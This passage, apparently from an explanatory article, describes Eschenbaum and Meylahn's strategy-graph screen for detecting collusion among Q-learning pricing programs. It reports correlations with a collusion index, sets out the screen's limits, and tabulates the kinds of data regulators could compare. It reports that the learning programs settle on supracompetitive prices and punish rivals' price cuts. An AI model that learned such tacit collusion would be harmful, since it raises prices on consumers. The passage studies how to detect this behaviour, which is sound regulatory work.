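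Across all 101 equilibria, the bottleneck lies on at least five of eight possible paths whenever the largest part of the graph leads to the monopoly price, and on only one whenever that part leads to the Nash price. On average, 2.5 arrows lead into the attractor in the first group and 6.75 in the second. These differences are the basis for the paper's proposal that an authority should look for strong bottlenecks and few direct routes to the attractor.

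They then tested the idea on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs. There were 15 possible prices, so each graph had 225 points. They varied how much the programs valued future profits, so that some pairs ended up near the Nash price and others well above it. They compared each graph with the pair's *collusion index*, which is Calvano and colleagues' measure of profit gain on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Correlation with the collusion index |
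|---|---|
| **Paths through the bottleneck** | +0.67 |
| **Arrows into the attractor** | −0.67 |
| **Average number of steps to the attractor** | +0.57 |

A correlation of 0.67 means the measure accounts for about 45% of the variation in the index. The correlation was weaker when the programs gave future profits little weight and hardly any colluded. When they gave future profits the most weight, the correlation for the bottleneck reached 0.73. In that group, the typical pair with an index above 0.8 had a bottleneck on 223 of the 224 possible paths. The programs hardly ever learned the permanent punishments that the measures miss.

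The first two measures also worked with another learning algorithm and with programs paired with unfamiliar rivals, though some correlations were weaker. The average number of steps was much less useful with unfamiliar rivals, where its correlation fell to 0.18.

These correlations don't show how well the graphs separate punishment from poor learning, because the index measures only profit. Two programs that always charge the monopoly price have an index of 1 even if neither would punish a price cut. Their graph correctly differs from the graph of programs that punish, but this difference lowers the correlation with the index.

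Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe their method as a screen, not a finding of collusion, and they offer no cutoff that works across markets. A bottleneck can also come from a practical constraint, or from arbitrary prices in situations that the program rarely met while learning. The graph also grows quickly with the number of sellers and the length of their memory. Two sellers with 15 prices and two periods of memory require 50,625 points, and five sellers with one period of memory require 759,375. Sampling only some of the points might miss the punishment. The authority must also check that the frozen programs are the ones the sellers use, and the graph won't show how the programs would change if they kept learning.

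### The kinds of data compared

| Data | What the analyst calculates | What it can tell apart | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate frequencies** | Whether any correlated equilibrium fits, and the smallest total regret | Frequencies that some equilibrium could produce from those that none could | Which prices occurred together |
| **All sellers' prices, matched by date** | Each seller's actual swap regret, given costs and demand | Taking turns from always matching | Whether the sellers agreed to take turns |
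| **All bids in a tender, with information on costs** | Unexplained correlation, gains from changing bids, and who wins close contests | Rotation due to costs from rotation by agreement | A cartel that raises every bid by the same percentage |
| **One seller's prices, sales and price probabilities** | Estimated swap regret, without rivals' prices or a demand model | A seller that responds well to its market from one that doesn't | Why a seller responds badly, and any seller that experiments too little |
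| **Responses to a forced price cut** | The rival's next prices, and whether the cut would have paid | Punishment from a failure to learn | Responses in situations that nobody tested |
| **Complete answers from frozen programs** | The strategy graph | Temporary punishment from no response, without cost or demand data | Permanent punishment if the points have no price labels, later learning, and any agreement between the firms |
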